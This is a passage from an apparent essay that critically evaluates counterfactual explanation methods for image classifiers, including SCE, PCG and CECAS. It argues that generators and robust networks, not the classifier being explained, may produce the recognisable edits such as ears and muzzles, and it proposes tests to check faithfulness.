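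When Bender and colleagues removed the smoothing, SCE changed the classifier's prediction for only 2% of the squares, although the classifier relied heavily on the background. They think that searches without smoothing get stuck on plateaus or at local minima. A classifier's gradient at one image can therefore miss features that matter over larger changes, and a smoothed copy of the classifier can help find them. This is the best argument for using a second network to guide the search.

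Their measure of faithfulness is harder to interpret. A counterfactual counts as faithful if it also changes the answer of a new network, trained from different starting weights to imitate the classifier. On tissue samples, SCE scored 100% and ACE 29.2%. The test screens out perturbations that fool only one network. But it rejects counterfactuals that reveal a quirk specific to the original classifier, even though these are faithful to that classifier. The test also favors SCE, which searches for counterfactuals on an imitation of the same classifier.

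PCG's evaluation provides less evidence about what the classifier uses. On photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, PCG changed the classifier's answer 95% of the time, about as often as four earlier methods that also search a generator's codes (92% to 98%). It did much better on measures of realism and closeness, especially those computed with robust networks. One of these, the semantic margin, uses a robust network that was not part of the search to measure whether a counterfactual is nearer to real images of the target class than to other images. PCG averaged 0.74 and the best earlier method 0.05. (A later table gives 0.42 for what appears to be the same setting of PCG, which is still much higher.) This is evidence that the counterfactual of a cat really looks like a dog, but not that this resemblance was necessary to change the classifier's answer.

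Only two of these measures use the classifier being explained. One is the rate of changed answers. The other divides the rise in the target class's logit by the size of the change in the classifier's second-to-last layer. PCG scored 0.43 on this ratio, and the best earlier method scored 0.25. Since the last layer is linear, the ratio depends only on how well the change in the second-to-last layer lines up with the target class's weights. It doesn't show whether the ears, the fur or some faint texture in the image produced that change.

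### Where the recognisable features come from

A counterfactual image can look convincing for reasons unrelated to why it changes the classifier's answer. The earlier classifier has weights $(1, 3)$ on ear shape and faint texture, and gives an image a score of −0.9. If a diffusion model passes on changes to the ears in full but only a tenth of any change to the texture, the filtered gradient is $(1, 0.3)$. Moving the image along this gradient reaches the boundary after a change of $(0.47, 0.14)$. About 92% of the squared length of that change is in the ears, so a viewer would conclude that the classifier mostly looks at ears, although texture accounts for 90% of the squared length of the classifier's own gradient.

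The texture still contributes $3 \times 0.14 \approx 0.43$ of the 0.9 by which the score rises. With only the visible change to the ears, the score would reach about −0.43 and the classifier would not change its answer.

Freiesleben's article shows counterfactual digits in which adding or removing a stroke at the lower left turns a five into a six or the reverse, and suggests that a postal service might conclude from them that its classifier has a robust understanding of digits. That conclusion may be mistaken, because the method that produced the images, by Van Looveren and Klaise, uses prototypes of the classes to make its results realistic. It would tend to draw a proper digit even if the classifier responded to something else. The same figure includes a zero with a few stray dots around it that a digit classifier classifies as a five.

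PCG faces the same doubt. The PCG paper applies the method to a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121, and for both it changed mainly the ears, muzzle and fur while keeping the pose and background. The paper takes this as a sign that the method works for different classifiers. But the generator and the robust network were not part of either classifier, and the images would also be similar if those two determined the result. In another test, PCG was run 15 times per image from different photographs of the target class and produced similar counterfactuals each time. This shows that the choice of photograph matters little, but the generator and the robust network stayed the same in every run.

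Some methods deliberately exclude part of what the classifier uses. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) divide what a classifier has learned into causal factors, which determine the true label, and spurious ones, which only correlate with it. Their method, CECAS, follows a targeted attack's gradient through a diffusion model and adds a penalty for changing the spurious factors. They admit that "the explained model may rely on such factors" but argue that changing them rarely gives a meaningful or actionable explanation. For a traffic sign, for example, they consider a change to the sign's content more informative than a change to its shape.

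For a classifier that recognises stop signs by their shape, this would produce a picture with different writing on the sign, which would hide the classifier's faulty reliance on shape. Like the income-only change in the loan example, such a change is good advice about the world but poor evidence of how the classifier decides. An explanation of the classifier has to show what causes its answer, which can differ from what causes the true label.

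Separating the causal factors from the spurious ones is also hard. Qiao and colleagues assume that the two are independent, and they train an extra classifier to predict the label from the spurious factors alone. But if the causal factors determine the label and the spurious factors are independent of them, the spurious factors contain no information about the label for the extra classifier to learn.

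### How the methods' inventors answer

The PCG paper stresses that the robust network used to measure distances is never the classifier being explained. A separate robust network does the scoring, so the method can't score well simply by doing well on its own distance measure. This is a good answer to a charge of circular evaluation, but it doesn't resolve the doubt about faithfulness, which arises because the network that determines what counts as a small change is not the one whose decision needs explaining.

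The researchers also compared PCG with a search that uses no robust distance but explains a robust classifier. PCG's images were the most realistic, scoring 9.4 on a measure of how far the statistics of the images differ from those of real ones, computed with a robust network (lower is better). The search scored 16.6 with the robust classifier and 39.7 with a standard one. The researchers count this in favour of PCG, but the search's less realistic images for the robust classifier may better show what the classifier relies on, because more of their content comes from the classifier itself. Both methods still use a generator, whereas Santurkar and colleagues followed a robust classifier's gradient without one.

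A more general defence is that a counterfactual can be true without being a complete explanation. If the edited image changes the classifier's output, it is true that the classifier would have answered differently with that image, and Wachter and colleagues always said that a counterfactual describes only some of the dependencies behind a decision. This defence is fair as long as nobody concludes that the visible part of the edit was responsible, or that whatever stayed the same didn't matter. However, someone looking at a picture of a cat with a dog's muzzle could easily draw both conclusions.

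Bender and colleagues have the strongest reply, because they tested whether counterfactuals lead to the right repair. But the shortcuts they tested, such as a tag or a bright background, were all things that a person can see or name and a diffusion model can draw. The tests don't show what happens when the classifier relies on a faint non-robust feature, which the diffusion model is used to remove.

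Such a test could use the networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on random targets, since they must rely largely on faint patterns. If a method explained their decisions with the same muzzles and ears as it does for an ordinary network, most of the meaning in its explanations would have come from the method. A simpler check, which works for any classifier, is to separate a finished counterfactual into its visible edit and the faint remainder, apply each alone to the original image, and see which one changes the prediction.
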